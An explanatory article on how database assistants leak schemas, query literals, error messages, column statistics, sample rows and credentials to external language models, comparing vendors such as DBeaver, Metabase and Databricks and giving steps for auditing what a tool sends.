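# Data leakage when database software sends schemas and queries to external language models

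## How a database assistant uses a remote language model

A database assistant is a feature of database software that lets people ask for data in ordinary language. The user types a question, a language model turns it into a query, and the software runs the query on the database. The model usually runs on another company's computers, so each question sends some text out of the user's organisation. Data leakage here means that names, queries or records from the database reach people or companies with no right to them, or stay on systems where nobody meant to keep them. What can leak depends on what the software sends to the model, which depends on how the assistant works.

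### Databases, queries and models

A database is an organised store of records. In a relational database, the most common kind, the records are stored in tables. A table of patients has one row for each patient and one column for each kind of fact, such as name or diagnosis. The *schema* describes this structure: the tables, their columns, the type of data in each column, and the keys that connect tables. A primary key is a column whose value identifies a row, such as a patient number. A foreign key is a column that holds the primary key of a row in another table, so that an admission record can point to a patient. The schema does not include the patient records themselves, which are in the rows and make up the database's content.

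People get data out of a database by writing *queries* in a language called SQL. They usually write them in a *database client*, a program that holds the database's address and password, sends queries to the database and displays the rows that come back (the *result set*).

A *language model* is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces text in response to a text input called the *prompt*. Other software reaches a remote model through an API call, which sends a message in a fixed format over the internet and brings back a reply. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* shows a minimal example. The request names a model, limits the length of the reply and carries the message "Hello, Claude". The reply contains "Hello!" and a measure of how much text was processed. A database assistant's API call has the same form but a much longer message. The model has no connection of its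 own to the database, so the message must contain all the database information needed for the reply.

### One question, step by step

*MaskSQL* (Abedini, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2025), a paper on hiding sensitive names from remote models, uses a hospital database as its example, slightly adapted here. The database has three tables. `Patients` holds each patient's number, name, HIV status, diagnosis and treatment. `Hospital` holds each hospital's number, name and address. `Admissions` records which patient entered which hospital on which date. A doctor who knows little SQL wants to know how many HIV-positive patients New York Hospital admitted, and types that question into the client.

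The client first collects schema metadata. Databases keep this in a catalog, a set of built-in tables that describe all the others. Software can query the catalog like any other table. *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) presents a program for Oracle databases that reads the list of columns from the catalog when it starts, picks out the tables that seem relevant to a question, and adds them to the prompt.

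Next the client assembles the prompt. According to *How to Prompt LLMs for Text-to-SQL* (2023), a typical one has an instruction, a description of the database, the user's question and sometimes a few worked examples. Without worked examples, the doctor's question becomes something like this:

```
Write one SQL query that answers the question below.
Use only the tables and columns in the schema.
Return the SQL and nothing else.
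```

Schema:
CREATE TABLE Patients (
  pid         integer PRIMARY KEY,
  name        text,
  hiv_status  integer,
  diagnosis   text,
  treatment   text
);
CREATE TABLE Hospital (
  hid         integer PRIMARY KEY,
  name        text,
  address     text
);
CREATE TABLE Admissions (
  aid         integer PRIMARY KEY,
  pid         integer REFERENCES Patients(pid),
  hid         integer REFERENCES Hospital(hid),
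  date        date
);

Question:
How many HIV-positive patients did New York Hospital admit?
```

The doctor typed only the last line. The client added the rest, often without displaying it, and sends the whole text to the model. The reply is a query:

```
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT p.pid)
FROM Patients AS p
JOIN Admissions AS a ON a.pid = p.pid
JOIN Hospital AS h ON h.hid = a.hid
WHERE h.name = 'New York Hospital'
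  AND p.hiv_status = 1;
```

The `JOIN` lines connect each patient to their admissions and each admission to a hospital. The `WHERE` lines keep only the matching rows, and the first line counts each patient once, even if they were admitted several times. The client then runs the query over its own connection to the database and shows the doctor the count.

Some database assistants send the language model the information it needs to write a query, but not the query's results. AskDB is a software component for building such assistants. Its *Privacy model* documentation describes a request that contains the question, the schema and the name of the SQL dialect. The surrounding application runs the SQL, and the results stay between that application and the database.

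No row of the hospital's data has left at this point, but Abedini and colleagues point out that the prompt discloses the existence of a table of patients, a column for HIV status and a possible value in that column. The prompt also includes the question as the doctor typed it, so if the doctor had asked about a patient by name, the provider would have received the name too.

### Why the schema has to go and the rows mostly do not

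A SQL query must use the exact names of tables and columns. If the column is `hiv_status` and the query mentions `HIVStatus`, the database returns an error. Mishra and colleagues measured how much this matters with 500 questions on a live Oracle database. GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, answered 2.2% correctly with no schema in the prompt and 62.0% with a hand-written description of the tables. The columns had names such as `O_ORDERDATE`, and without the description the model tended to write plausible names that did not exist.

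Stronger models are better at guessing table and column names they haven't been given, as long as they have related text to guess from. Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?*, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a glossary of business terms for each database but withheld the real table and column names. It still completed 76.8% of 135 tasks, because the terms closely resembled the names (these public test databases may also have been in its training data). A lookup tool that supplied the real names raised this to 88.4%. The researchers then replaced every table and column name with a code such as `t_8e107`. The model now completed 22.2% of tasks without the lookup tool and 87.4% with it. Its successes without the tool came from sample SQL in the glossary that happened to contain the new codes, and it failed all 24 tasks where no code appeared.

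A company database full of old abbreviations is probably closer to the coded version than to the original, so vendors of database clients treat names as the minimum to send. DBeaver's *Data privacy*, for example, states that the client sends table and column names by default because the model could not translate requests accurately without them.

Rows are less necessary than the schema. In tests by Abedini and colleagues, GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, wrote correct queries for 75.66% of 300 hard questions when given only the question and the schema. *Probing Ambiguity* (Yin, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the bank Capital One, compared prompts containing the complete database with prompts containing only the schema, using a set of questions, some of them ambiguous. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system's F1 score, which penalises both missed and superfluous answers, fell from 0.729 with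 the complete database to 0.679 with the schema alone, a loss of about 7%.

The loss occurs because the schema does not show how the database records values. *Same Data, Different Schemas* (2026) describes a model that filtered on "clip" where the stored value was "Clip". Such a query runs without an error but finds nothing. In the hospital example, `hiv_status` is a whole number, and nothing in the prompt shows that 1 means positive. If the model assumes it does but the hospital records positive as 2, the doctor gets a wrong count with no warning. *PV-SQL* (2026) attributes about 41% of the failed tasks it examined to misunderstandings of the database, a broader category that includes this kind of error.

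Developers therefore have a reason to include some data in the schema description. *SIRIUS-SQL* (2026) shows a plain schema next to an enriched one, in which a comment after each column lists up to six values from the database. Applied to `Patients`, that format would put real names and diagnoses into the prompt before anyone had asked for a record. Adding stored values that matched the question raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.6 percentage points, depending on the model and on how much of the schema the prompt included. This may understate the benefit of including values, because the system also ran its queries and repaired those that returned no results, which gave it another way to find out what the columns contained.

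### The two moments at which data can leave

After the query has run, the user or the software may ask the model to explain or summarise the results, which means the model has to receive them. Jarl Nelson, who works on an assistant for investment data, distinguishes this step from writing the query in *The privacy trade-off no AI agent paper wants to discuss* (2026). He argues that vendors who promise to send no customer data to a model are usually describing only the query-writing step.

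According to Sisense's *Data Flow Per Feature*, the documentation of an analytics product, the software sends a user's question to an external model along with table and column names, relationships, data types and example queries. The software checks the query the model returns by having the datasource produce an execution plan, and the user's browser then runs the query. A separate feature, Narrative, runs a query and sends the resulting data to the external model, which writes the text.

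For the doctor's question, the second request would contain a single number. If the doctor instead asked for a list of the same patients with their treatments, and a summary of that list, the second request would contain their names, their treatments and the fact that they all have HIV. The data sent depends on the question, even when the schema and software are the same.

The client can avoid the second transmission by showing the rows in a grid. *FACTS* (2025) describes another way, in which the remote model writes the SQL and a summary template from the schema and the question, and local software runs the SQL and fills in the template. Nelson's product sends result rows because he thinks a written answer is much easier to use than a grid.

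A product labeled "schema-only" may still send database rows to a remote model. Yin and colleagues use the label for the context their system gives the model, but a later step in the same system receives query results so it can ask the user which of two readings they meant. If a remote model carries out that step, the system sends it rows from the database.

### Assistants that run queries themselves

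In the cycle above, the client makes one request for the SQL and perhaps one more for a summary. Many newer assistants are *agents*, which means that the model can use tools provided by the software, such as one that lists tables and one that executes SQL. When the model's reply contains a tool call, the software runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final answer, so the two moments alternate, often several times for one question. The full version of the agent that Khoeurn and colleagues tested made 4.0 tool calls per task on average with Gemini. One of its tools, which mainly translated business terms into SQL, also returned a few preview rows with each translation.

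An agent's intermediate queries can expose more data than its final answer. To check the values in `hiv_status`, an agent might run `SELECT DISTINCT hiv_status FROM Patients`, which reveals a handful of codes. It could just as easily run `SELECT * FROM Patients LIMIT 5`, which sends five complete patient records to the provider even though the doctor asked only for a count. *PV-SQL* uses such probing as a method because it improves accuracy. Commercial clients offer it too, some behind a setting or a permission prompt. DBeaver's *Advanced Metadata Read Actions* describes optional functions that use a small sample of rows, and Oracle's *Working with Public LLMs* describes an assistant that may ask for access to metadata, source code, data editors and the database connection configuration.

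### Why earlier results travel again

A remote model does not retain a conversation between API calls, so the client normally resends the whole conversation with each follow-up question. Anthropic's interface works this way by default, and Anthropic requires developers to return the records of earlier tool calls unchanged while the model is using tools. *What the AI sees*, the documentation for datasight, a small open tool for asking questions about datasets, warns that a sensitive result stays in the conversation and is sent again with each further question until the user starts a new chat.

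Suppose the doctor asks for the list of patients, has the assistant summarise it, and then asks on which weekday the hospital admits the most people. The third question has nothing to do with HIV, but the request containing it still includes the list.

Providers also offer to store the conversation so that the client sends only new content. OpenAI's *conversation state* guide describes this option, and Anthropic has a similar one in beta. This reduces traffic, but the model still processes the earlier turns, which OpenAI counts as input. The provider also keeps a copy of the conversation for as long as its terms allow.

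### Who can receive the text

Some clients, such as AskDB, contact the model provider directly from the user's machine, while others relay the request through the client vendor's servers. A vendor can also receive a copy separately. For example, JetBrains' *Data handling* describes an opt-in programme that collects the full exchange between the user and the model.

After reaching the vendor, a request may pass through a router, a service that accepts requests in one format and forwards them to one of several companies that host models. The manual page *AI Assistant*, for another database tool, lists settings for Anthropic, services compatible with OpenAI's interface, and the router OpenRouter.

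The model provider is the company whose computers run the model. This is not always the company that developed the model. Amazon, for example, hosts Anthropic's models on its Bedrock service. The provider has subcontractors, such as firms that rent servers to it or process data on its behalf. If the user runs a model on the same machine as the client, with a program such as Ollama, the prompt need not go to the provider or its subcontractors.

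## What each kind of transmitted content reveals

The harm from a prompt that reaches the wrong reader depends on its contents. A list of table names may be of no use to that reader, while a password can give access to the whole database. Vendors usually distinguish metadata, which they send to the model, from data, which they withhold. Louie, an assistant for data analysts, offers the two as settings, according to its documentation page *LLM Authorization*. At the "metadata" level, the model receives the user's question, the schema and earlier outputs, but no table values. According to the same page, some information still leaks at this level, such as the analyst's intent and "special values in queries".

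The distinction between data and metadata is unclear in practice, because databases copy stored values into several places that most people would call metadata. The kinds of content below are listed roughly from least to most revealing.

### Table and column names

The schema in the doctor's prompt reveals what the hospital records, but nothing about any individual patient. Most of it is easy to guess, and many company schemas are even more predictable, with tables for customers, orders and invoices. datasight's documentation warns that a name such as `salary_usd` may itself be sensitive, though that name reveals little about the organisation. Names matter more when they describe something the organisation has not announced. For example, a table called `layoff_candidates_q3` reveals a plan for layoffs even if the table is empty.

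Two security specialists disagreed in an Illinois court about whether a schema also helps someone break into the database. In 2018 Matt Chapman asked the city of Chicago for the tables, columns and data types of CANVAS, its parking-ticket database, and the city refused. According to the Illinois Supreme Court's summary of the testimony in *Chapman v. Chicago Department of Finance* (2023), Bruce Coffing, the city's chief information security officer, said that an intruder who does not know whether a column is `L_name` or `last_name` has to guess, and that wrong guesses alert the defenders. He also said the schema could help with SQL injection, in which an attacker enters SQL where a program expects ordinary input, such as a name, and the database runs it.

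Thomas Ptacek, a vulnerability researcher, testified for Chapman that the schema is one of the first things he would get out of a SQL injection attack, so he would not need it beforehand. In *I Went To SQL Injection Court* (2025), his account of the trial, he adds that injection flaws are in an application's source code and that nobody finds them by reading a schema. An attacker's few wrong guesses would not stand out, because automated programs probe every system on the internet all day. He conceded in court that an attacker who wants Social Security numbers could read schemas to find out which system holds them.

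The trial judge found Ptacek persuasive, and an appeals court upheld the decision. The Illinois Supreme Court reversed it based on the wording of the law, classing the schema as a "file layout", which state agencies may withhold without showing that disclosure would do harm. The reversal therefore did little to resolve the technical question, on which Ptacek has the better arguments.

Albe, writing on a PostgreSQL mailing list in 2023, saw no problem with every user knowing that he has a table `purchase` with a column `credit_card_nr`, provided the permissions are right. He considered hiding the names "security by obscurity", protection that fails once somebody discovers the secret. His argument is about people who already have a login, which a model provider does not, but it applies at least as strongly to an outsider who cannot connect. For bare names, then, business confidentiality is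 a better reason for caution than system security.

### Comments, keys and allowed values

A fuller schema description includes text that people wrote for their colleagues and lists of the values a column may contain:

```
COMMENT ON COLUMN Patients.treatment IS
  'B = placebo group. Do not tell ward staff.';

CREATE TYPE client AS ENUM ('Northgate Bank', 'Orrin Foods');
```

The comment discloses how a clinical trial assigns its treatments. The second statement, from an imaginary advertising agency, creates an enumerated type, a column type whose definition lists every permitted value. Here the values are the names of the agency's clients, so the software discloses them whenever it sends the full schema. Keys and constraints usually reveal less. A foreign key from `complaints` to `doctors` shows that the hospital tracks complaints by doctor, but it doesn't name any doctors.

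Database permissions do little to protect comments. According to PostgreSQL's manual, any user connected to a database can see all the comments on its objects, so security-critical information should be kept out of them. If an administrator gives the assistant a login with access to only three tables, it can still see the comments on the others.

Some of this material is still worth sending. A comment such as "1 = positive" on `hiv_status` would have removed the risk of a wrong count in the doctor's query. But software that collects comments automatically cannot easily tell that comment from the note about the placebo.

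### The source of views and procedures

A view is a saved query that people can use as if it were a table. A stored procedure is a small program kept inside the database. Both contain the organisation's rules in executable form, as in this example from a bank:

```
CREATE VIEW transfers_to_review AS
SELECT * FROM transfers
WHERE amount > 9000
  AND account_id NOT IN (10442, 10977);
```

Anyone who reads the definition learns that transfers at or below 9,000 avoid review and that the bank exempts two accounts. The definition includes the real numbers of those accounts, even though it is not a stored row.

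Source code is also more useful to an attacker than a schema. Ptacek testified that knowing the tables and columns would not make his attacks quieter, but that knowing the application's source would make him "substantially less noisy". He was talking about the application that queries the database, but stored procedures often contain part of that application's code. A procedure that builds SQL by joining pieces of text may contain the flaw that SQL injection exploits. Anyone with a login can read this source in PostgreSQL, as noted in the message Albe was answering.

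To write a query against a view, the model needs only the view's name and columns. It needs the view's SQL definition when the user asks it to explain or change the view, or when the name is too vague to show what the view contains.

### Query text and the values in it

People often give an assistant a query that they have already written and ask it to correct or speed it up. The query goes to the model with its literals, the actual values in the conditions:

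```
SELECT diagnosis, treatment
FROM Patients
WHERE name = 'Maria Jensen' AND hiv_status = 1;
```

Anyone who reads the prompt learns that somebody at the hospital is looking for Maria Jensen among its HIV-positive patients, even though no row has left the database. The suspicion that she has HIV may be wrong, but it could still harm her if it got out.

Queries also reveal what the person asking is interested in, the "analyst intent" mentioned in Louie's documentation. If an analyst at an investment firm repeatedly asks about the debts of one small manufacturer, the questions alone suggest a deal. Disclosing them harms the firm and perhaps the manufacturer.

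The finished query must contain the right name, but the software does not have to send that name to the model. Abedini and colleagues argue that the model needs the link between the words of the question and the parts of the schema, and that specific names and values do not affect the structure of the SQL. In their hospital example, local software can replace "New York Hospital" with `V1`, add a note identifying the column `V1` belongs to, and put the real value back afterwards.

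### Error messages and query plans

When a query fails, the obvious next step is to send the error message to the assistant. Many messages contain only the name of a missing column. Others quote stored data. PostgreSQL's *Release Notes* record a change that made uniqueness errors report the values responsible, with `Key (x)=(2) already exists` as the example, and PostgreSQL's *Conflicts*, a manual page for a version still in support, shows a message in the same form. With an email column in a clinic's database, it would look like this:

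```
ERROR:  duplicate key value violates unique constraint "hiv_clinic_email_key"
DETAIL:  Key (email)=(m.jensen@example.org) already exists.
```

In a clinic's database, a duplicate-key error that includes a person's address reveals that she is already registered with the clinic. If the uniqueness rule covers a combination of columns, the error message includes a value for each of them, as Bytebase's guide *ERROR 23505* shows.

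The error message from a failed CHECK constraint can disclose as much as a sample row. A CHECK constraint is a rule that every row must satisfy, for example that a discharge date may not precede an admission date. *When a row fails a CHECK constraint, show row's contents in errdetail* (Lane, 2011) describes a change to PostgreSQL that prints the contents of the failing row, to help people find it when they load many rows at once. Each field is cut at 64 bytes, which is enough for a name, a telephone number or a diagnosis.

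PostgreSQL's developers treated constraint error messages as a leak between users of the same database. The security notice *CVE-2014-8161* warned that these messages could display values from columns the user had no right to see. Frost (2015), in *Fix column-privilege leak in error-message paths*, restricted the messages to columns that the user had supplied or was allowed to read. This restriction does not protect the clinic's data, because the doctor is entitled to see the patient's address. The message therefore still appears in the doctor's session, and the assistant forwards it to a company that is not entitled to see it.

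A query plan describes how the database will carry out a query, including which tables it will read, in what order, and how many rows it expects at each step. The plan repeats the query's conditions, usually with their literals. PostgreSQL's `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` command also runs the query and reports the actual number of rows. For the query about Maria Jensen, a final count of 1 would confirm that the hospital has an HIV-positive patient of that name. A user who pastes the plan to ask why the query is slow would disclose this without sending any of her record.

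### Column statistics

To estimate how many rows a condition will match, a database keeps statistics about each column, and some of these are values copied from the table. PostgreSQL's *pg_stats* documents a view that displays them. Its field `most_common_vals` lists a column's most frequent values, and `most_common_freqs` gives the share of rows with each. Another field, `histogram_bounds`, lists values that divide the rest of the column into groups of about equal size. For `Patients`, a small part of the output might be:

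```
diagnosis  most_common_vals    {hypertension,asthma,HIV}
diagnosis  most_common_freqs   {0.21,0.12,0.04}
name       histogram_bounds    {"Ann Abbot","Maria Jensen","Zoe Young"}
```

The first two lines describe the hospital's patients as a group, which may interest a competitor or an insurer. The third contains the names of three patients. In a small table, where a group may hold only one value, the list can nearly reproduce the column.

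PostgreSQL's access rules treat statistics as data. PostgreSQL's *Planner Statistics and Security* explains that only superusers, administrators with unrestricted rights, may read the table that stores the statistics, because other users could use it to learn what is in other people's tables. A more readable view shows users statistics only for tables they may read. However, PostgreSQL's *CVE-2025-8713* (2025) announced a fix for a flaw that let users obtain sampled values, including histograms and lists of common values, that the access rules should have hidden. The notice rated the flaw as minor, at 3.1 out of 10. An assistant working through the doctor's login would not need such a flaw, since the doctor may read the table and therefore its statistics.

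Simple totals are less sensitive. datasight sends the number of rows in each table to help the model judge the size of the data, but a private company may not publish the row count of its `customers` table.

"Only metadata" is a safe description only if the vendor specifies what it includes. If it means table names, column names, data types and keys, no individual's record leaves the organisation, and the remaining exposure is often small for an ordinary business database. If it also covers comments, view definitions, error text or statistics, the prompt can contain real names and addresses even though the description is technically accurate.

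### Sample rows and result sets

Sample rows are complete records, so there is no need to infer anything from them:

```
pid   name          hiv_status  diagnosis  treatment
1042  Maria Jensen  1           HIV        dolutegravir
```

Vendors tend to stress how few rows they send. datasight's documentation states that "raw data values are never uploaded" but makes an exception for the small samples of result rows that the model uses to write its answer. Five rows may contain everything a hospital knows about five patients, even if they are a negligible part of its data on two million. A client that takes the first five rows of a table may also send the same five people's records repeatedly. Leaving out the name column helps less than it seems to, because a neighbour or an employer can sometimes recognise someone from an admission date and a rare diagnosis.

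Result sets vary more than any other kind of content in how much they reveal. A doctor's count of HIV-positive patients discloses less than many comments do, while a list of those patients exposes far more sensitive information than an equally long random sample of patients, because the query selects people by their diagnosis. A list of a company's twenty most profitable customers, with prices, is worth more to a competitor than the database's schema.

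### Credentials

The client connects to the database, so the model never needs a password to write SQL. Credentials get into prompts because people and programs store them alongside information the model needs.

The simplest route is a paste. A user who cannot connect to the database copies the connection string into the chat and asks what is wrong with it:

```
postgresql://records_admin:Winter26@db.hospital.example:5432/records
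```

A database connection string contains the user name, password, server address and database name. Anyone who has the string and can reach the server can log in.

SQL statements can also contain passwords. PostgreSQL's *CREATE ROLE* page gives the example `CREATE USER davide WITH PASSWORD 'jw8s0F4'` and warns that an unencrypted password in such a command may end up in the client's command history or the server's log. It recommends a separate command, `\password`, for changing passwords safely. If an assistant uses recent queries as context, or an administrator asks it to check a setup script, it sends any passwords in that text to the external model.

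A stored procedure that fetches data from a second database may have that database's password written into its code, and a client that sends procedure definitions to the model sends the password with them. Agents that can read files add another route. An agent investigating a failed connection may open the project's configuration file, and the file's contents then go to the model as tool output. datasight reads its own configuration file locally and does not send it, but a general coding agent working in the same folder has no such restriction unless someone sets one.

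Prompts are private, so it is hard to measure how often people overlook secrets like these in them, but public data gives some idea. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) reports that Truffle Security, a company that sells software for finding leaked credentials, scanned every public dataset on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and training data. The company tested the credentials it found and identified 221,303 different credentials that still worked, spread across 6,003 datasets.

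Of these, 8,594 were database logins. Many were for practice projects with names like `myfirstdatabase`, and the median database on MongoDB, the most common system among them, held 2.8 megabytes. But 94 databases were larger than a gigabyte, and the largest held 617.7 gigabytes. One login was for a server linked to a US defence contractor. Truffle Security looked only at sizes and similar metadata, not the contents.

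The scan covered published datasets, not prompts, so it does not measure how often database users send passwords to a model. But one case in the scan began when someone pasted code containing a working key for Amazon's cloud service into a chatbot. The conversation became part of LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Ayrey found about 18 copies of it. The key was tied to a Brazilian lending company.

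### The contents compared

The order of the table is approximate, since a careless comment can disclose more than a result set with one total in it.

| Content | Example | What it can reveal | Does the model need it to write SQL? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table and column names | `Patients.hiv_status` | What the organisation records; sometimes an unannounced plan | Yes, though placeholders can replace sensitive names |
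| Comments, keys and allowed values | `'B = placebo group'` | Internal notes, client lists, how records connect | Keys and value lists often help; comments help when names are unclear |
| View and procedure source | `WHERE amount > 9000` | Business rules, exempted accounts, flaws an attacker could use | Seldom, unless the task is to explain or change the source |
| Query text with literals | `name = 'Maria Jensen'` | Whom or what the user is looking into | It needs the structure; local software can fill in the values |
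| Error messages and query plans | `Key (email)=(m.jensen@example.org)` | Stored values, and whether a given person is in a table | Useful for repairs and tuning, usually without the quoted values |
| Column statistics | `most_common_vals` | Frequent values, real names, the make-up of a customer base | No, though common values can show how the database spells things |
| Sample rows | Five rows of `Patients` | Complete records of a few people | No, though they can improve accuracy |
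| Result sets | All HIV-positive patients and their treatments | Anything from one total to a selected list of people | No, only to check or explain the answer |
| Credentials | `records_admin:Winter26` | Access to everything that login can reach | Never |

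## Checking what a database tool sends

What a database tool sends depends on its design, its version and its settings, so two people using the same product can expose very different data. Anyone who has to approve or audit such a tool can check it in four steps:

1. Read the vendor's description of the data flow for the installed version.
2. Inspect the settings on the machine where the tool runs.
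3. Turn on the request log, if the tool has one.
4. Use the tool on a test database, and compare the log and the network traffic with the documentation.

### What the documentation promises

The most useful vendor pages give a complete list of what the software sends. Bytebase, a tool for managing database changes, sends table and column names but never table data, according to its page *AI Assistant*. The page links to the source file that builds the prompt, so a programmer can check the claim. The link opens the newest development code, so anyone running an older release needs that release's version of the file. Devart's *Attach a database* similarly says that attaching a database to the chat gives the assistant its structure but no data.

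TablePlus promises in *LLM Plugin* that its desktop client will never send data rows to a model. The client may send the SQL statements that create tables and views, which can contain values as well as names. Sending the statement for the bank's view of suspicious transfers, described earlier, would disclose the review threshold and two account numbers without breaking the promise.

Databricks, whose platform combines data storage with analysis tools, lists sample values and errors among the data it sends, alongside names and descriptions. The content differs by feature. The feature that drafts table comments sends names, column types, keys and existing comments. Genie Code, a coding assistant, sends earlier questions and the code in the current cell or tab. If the customer also allows models from partner companies, Genie Code works as an agent that can read cell outputs and sample data from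 tables. An approval for "Databricks AI" would therefore cover features that send very different data.

The analytics tool Metabase sends some query results to the model by default. According to Metabase's *AI privacy*, its assistant, Metabot, can run queries unless an administrator turns this off, and Metabase sends the model the column names and "a limited number of rows" from each result. Metabase doesn't say how many rows, and Metabot can run many queries in one conversation. Metabase also samples stored values, for example to find out whether a column contains "WI" or "Wisconsin", and sends the names and descriptions of up to five items the person recently viewed. The name of a dashboard called "Layoff planning" could therefore reach the provider along with an unrelated question. Metabase's explanation is helpful because few readers would guess this from the word "metadata".

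The Oracle assistant mentioned earlier is part of Database Navigator, an add-on for programming environments, and may ask for access to the connection configuration. Oracle does not list the fields in that configuration, so a tester should check whether it includes a user name or password before anyone clicks "Allow All".

JetBrains' description is the hardest to use because it rules nothing out. Its AI Assistant sends prompts, pieces of code, file types and "any other information that may be necessary for providing context". In DataGrip, its database client, JetBrains enables database skills by default, including running queries and retrieving the results. The "Read database data" setting, described in JetBrains' *AI Tools*, lets an agent run such queries in every database without confirmation and receive the results.

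EMS's SQL Manager for PostgreSQL attaches different material depending on the command. When the user asks for help with an error, it adds the error message and the statement that caused it.

A vendor's own pages can also be inconsistent. CloudBeaver is DBeaver's browser-based database tool. DBeaver states on its privacy page that it does not transmit table data. But DBeaver's *Data read actions* describes a function, new in CloudBeaver 26.1, that reads sample rows to give the model context. The privacy page is probably older than the function.

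The table gives the documented behaviour as of December 2026.

| Product | What the software adds to a request | Rows or results | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBeaver | Table and column names and data types; more structure if enabled | Sample rows in paid editions, if the function is on | The "Data read" box |
| CloudBeaver | Names and similar metadata | Sample rows, if the function is on, despite the privacy page | The server's tool settings |
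| TablePlus | Statements that create tables and views | Never, according to the vendor | Values inside view definitions |
| Bytebase | Table and column names | Never, according to the vendor | The prompt code for the installed release |
| JetBrains AI Assistant | Code and other context, with no complete list | Query results in DataGrip, through skills that are on by default | The skills and "Read database data" |
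| Databricks | Names, descriptions, sample values, errors, code and earlier questions | Data samples and cell outputs in Genie Code | Each feature, and the partner-model setting |
| Metabase | Names, sampled values, recently viewed items, error messages | Part of each query result, by default | Query execution |
| Oracle Database Navigator | Metadata, source code and connection configuration, on approval | Possibly, through access to data editors | What each approval covers |
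| SQL Manager | Queries, errors, plans and object definitions | Values inside errors and plans | What each command attaches |
| Devart | Database structure | None when attaching a database | Other attachments |

### Text the promise does not cover

A promise never to send table data covers only what the software adds to a prompt, not what the user types or pastes. If a doctor copies five patient records into the TablePlus chat and asks which are duplicates, the records go to the model as part of the question. Pasting a screenshot of the result grid also sends records, and DBeaver's chat has accepted images since version 26.2.3.

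Responsibility is less clear for text that the user did not write for the assistant. DBeaver's autocomplete uses the current query, its comments and the surrounding queries. If the doctor wrote a query about Maria Jensen an hour ago and now asks for a suggestion further down the same script, the software may send Jensen's name.

Stored values quoted in error messages cause a similar problem. This query tries to turn every patient's name into a number:

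```
SELECT CAST(name AS integer) FROM Patients;

ERROR:  invalid input syntax for type integer: "Maria Jensen"
```

If the doctor asks the assistant to fix the query, the name goes to the model, even though the doctor didn't type it and the software fetched no sample rows. Of the vendors in the table, Metabase warns about this most plainly.

The description may also not cover connections to other programs. Several products support MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard way of connecting models to tools. When someone connects an outside program to Metabase's MCP server, Metabase sends query results to that program. What happens to the results then depends on that program, so the reader also has to check its documentation.

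### How DBeaver's promise changed

DBeaver's documentation shows why the version matters. For version 25.1, released in June 2025, DBeaver's *Overview* promised "No Table Data", meaning that the client shared only metadata such as table and column names. According to DBeaver (2025), the same release added a button that asks the model to explain and fix an SQL error. Such a fix uses the error message, so a stored value in that message could reach the model even in this version.

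In version 25.2, released three months later, the promise held only by default. According to DBeaver's *AI assistance*, the client sent only table and column names unless the user chose to share sample data or more of the structure. DBeaver's *AI assistance settings* describes the new options in the paid editions, one to send sample data and another to set the number of rows. A separate feature analysed sample data to match the columns of two tables during a transfer. DBeaver's (2025) release notes for the Enterprise edition list many changes to the assistant but omit the sample-data option, so an administrator who read only those notes would not have learned about it.

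In December 2025, version 25.3 turned the option into a function called "Read table sample rows" (DBeaver, 2025). Under the old option, the client sent rows along with the schema. With the function, the client sends rows when the model calls the function. All such functions were off by default, and the user had to enable each one.

Version 26.0, released in March 2026, added a default sample count of 10 rows and a maximum of 200, according to the 26.0 version of DBeaver's *AI Assistant settings*. The current version of *AI Assistant settings* explains that the function returns 10 rows when the call does not specify a number, and can return at most 200. A call from the model can therefore return 200 rows without anyone changing a setting. Lowering the maximum would prevent this, but lowering the default would not.

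For a table with 12 columns, one use of the function can add this many cell values to a request:

```
12 columns × 10 rows   =   120 values
12 columns × 200 rows  = 2,400 values
```

One reading can therefore return at most 2,400 values. A table with fewer than 200 rows, such as the patient list of a small clinic, could be sent in full. The limit counts rows, not characters, so a single value might be a two-page medical letter. The limit also applies separately to each use of the function. If the model read three tables and the client kept all three results in the conversation, the next request could contain up to 7,200 values. The client also limits prompt size, and DBeaver shortens prompts that exceed that limit.

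DBeaver's documents conflict on whether the function is on by default in 26.0. In the release notes, DBeaver (2026) announced that "AI Functions are now enabled by default", but *Advanced metadata actions*, the manual page for the sample-row function, stated that it was off. Both could be true if DBeaver switched on the functions for transferring and comparing data, which the release notes give as examples, and left this one off. The manual page could also have kept a sentence from 25.3 that no longer applied.

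DBeaver's current manual does not make clear whether the data read function is on by default. Its *Data read actions* page no longer states that the function is off, and tells users to make sure that the "Data read" box is checked. The page still states that DBeaver sends only table and column names by default, although the settings page shows that it sends data types too. Administrators should assume that the function is on until they have seen that the box is unchecked.

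### Inspecting the settings

The settings show what a particular installation may send, and for DBeaver they resolve the question that the manual leaves open. In the current version, the user opens Preferences > AI > "Tools & MCP", selects "DBeaver Internal" and looks at the "Data read" box. According to DBeaver's *AI tools & MCP*, users can also set each tool to ask before every use or to run without asking. The free Community edition does not have these tools.

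DBeaver's options for sending object descriptions, foreign keys and primary keys are off by default, but autocomplete is on. The client can also read its provider settings from environment variables, which are stored outside the program and override the user's saved settings. DBeaver's *AI chat* explains that, since version 26.2, a user can switch a single conversation to another saved profile, and so to another provider. The default profile therefore doesn't show where every request goes.

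Some settings do not apply to every command. SQL Manager's *Context* describes a tab that controls what the software sends and how much. But if a user adds an object's definition to the chat through a menu command, the tab's filters do not apply and SQL Manager sends the full definition.

A tool can also send information that its settings exclude. DBeaver lets users limit its AI assistant to chosen tables, and the release notes for version 26.2.5 list a change that filters out "objects and relationships outside the configured context scope". Earlier versions presumably sent some of these to the model. If so, a user who had excluded a confidential table could not have discovered the problem by checking the settings.

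In a hosted product, the customer may be unable to inspect the AI assistant's settings. Bytebase's cloud version turns on Google's Gemini model automatically and hides those settings.

### Reading the request log

A request log records the text the client sends to the model, including parts the chat window does not show. To open it in JetBrains programs, the tester presses Shift twice and types "Open AI Assistant Requests Log in Editor". The log covers only the current session, so the tester should save a copy before closing the program.

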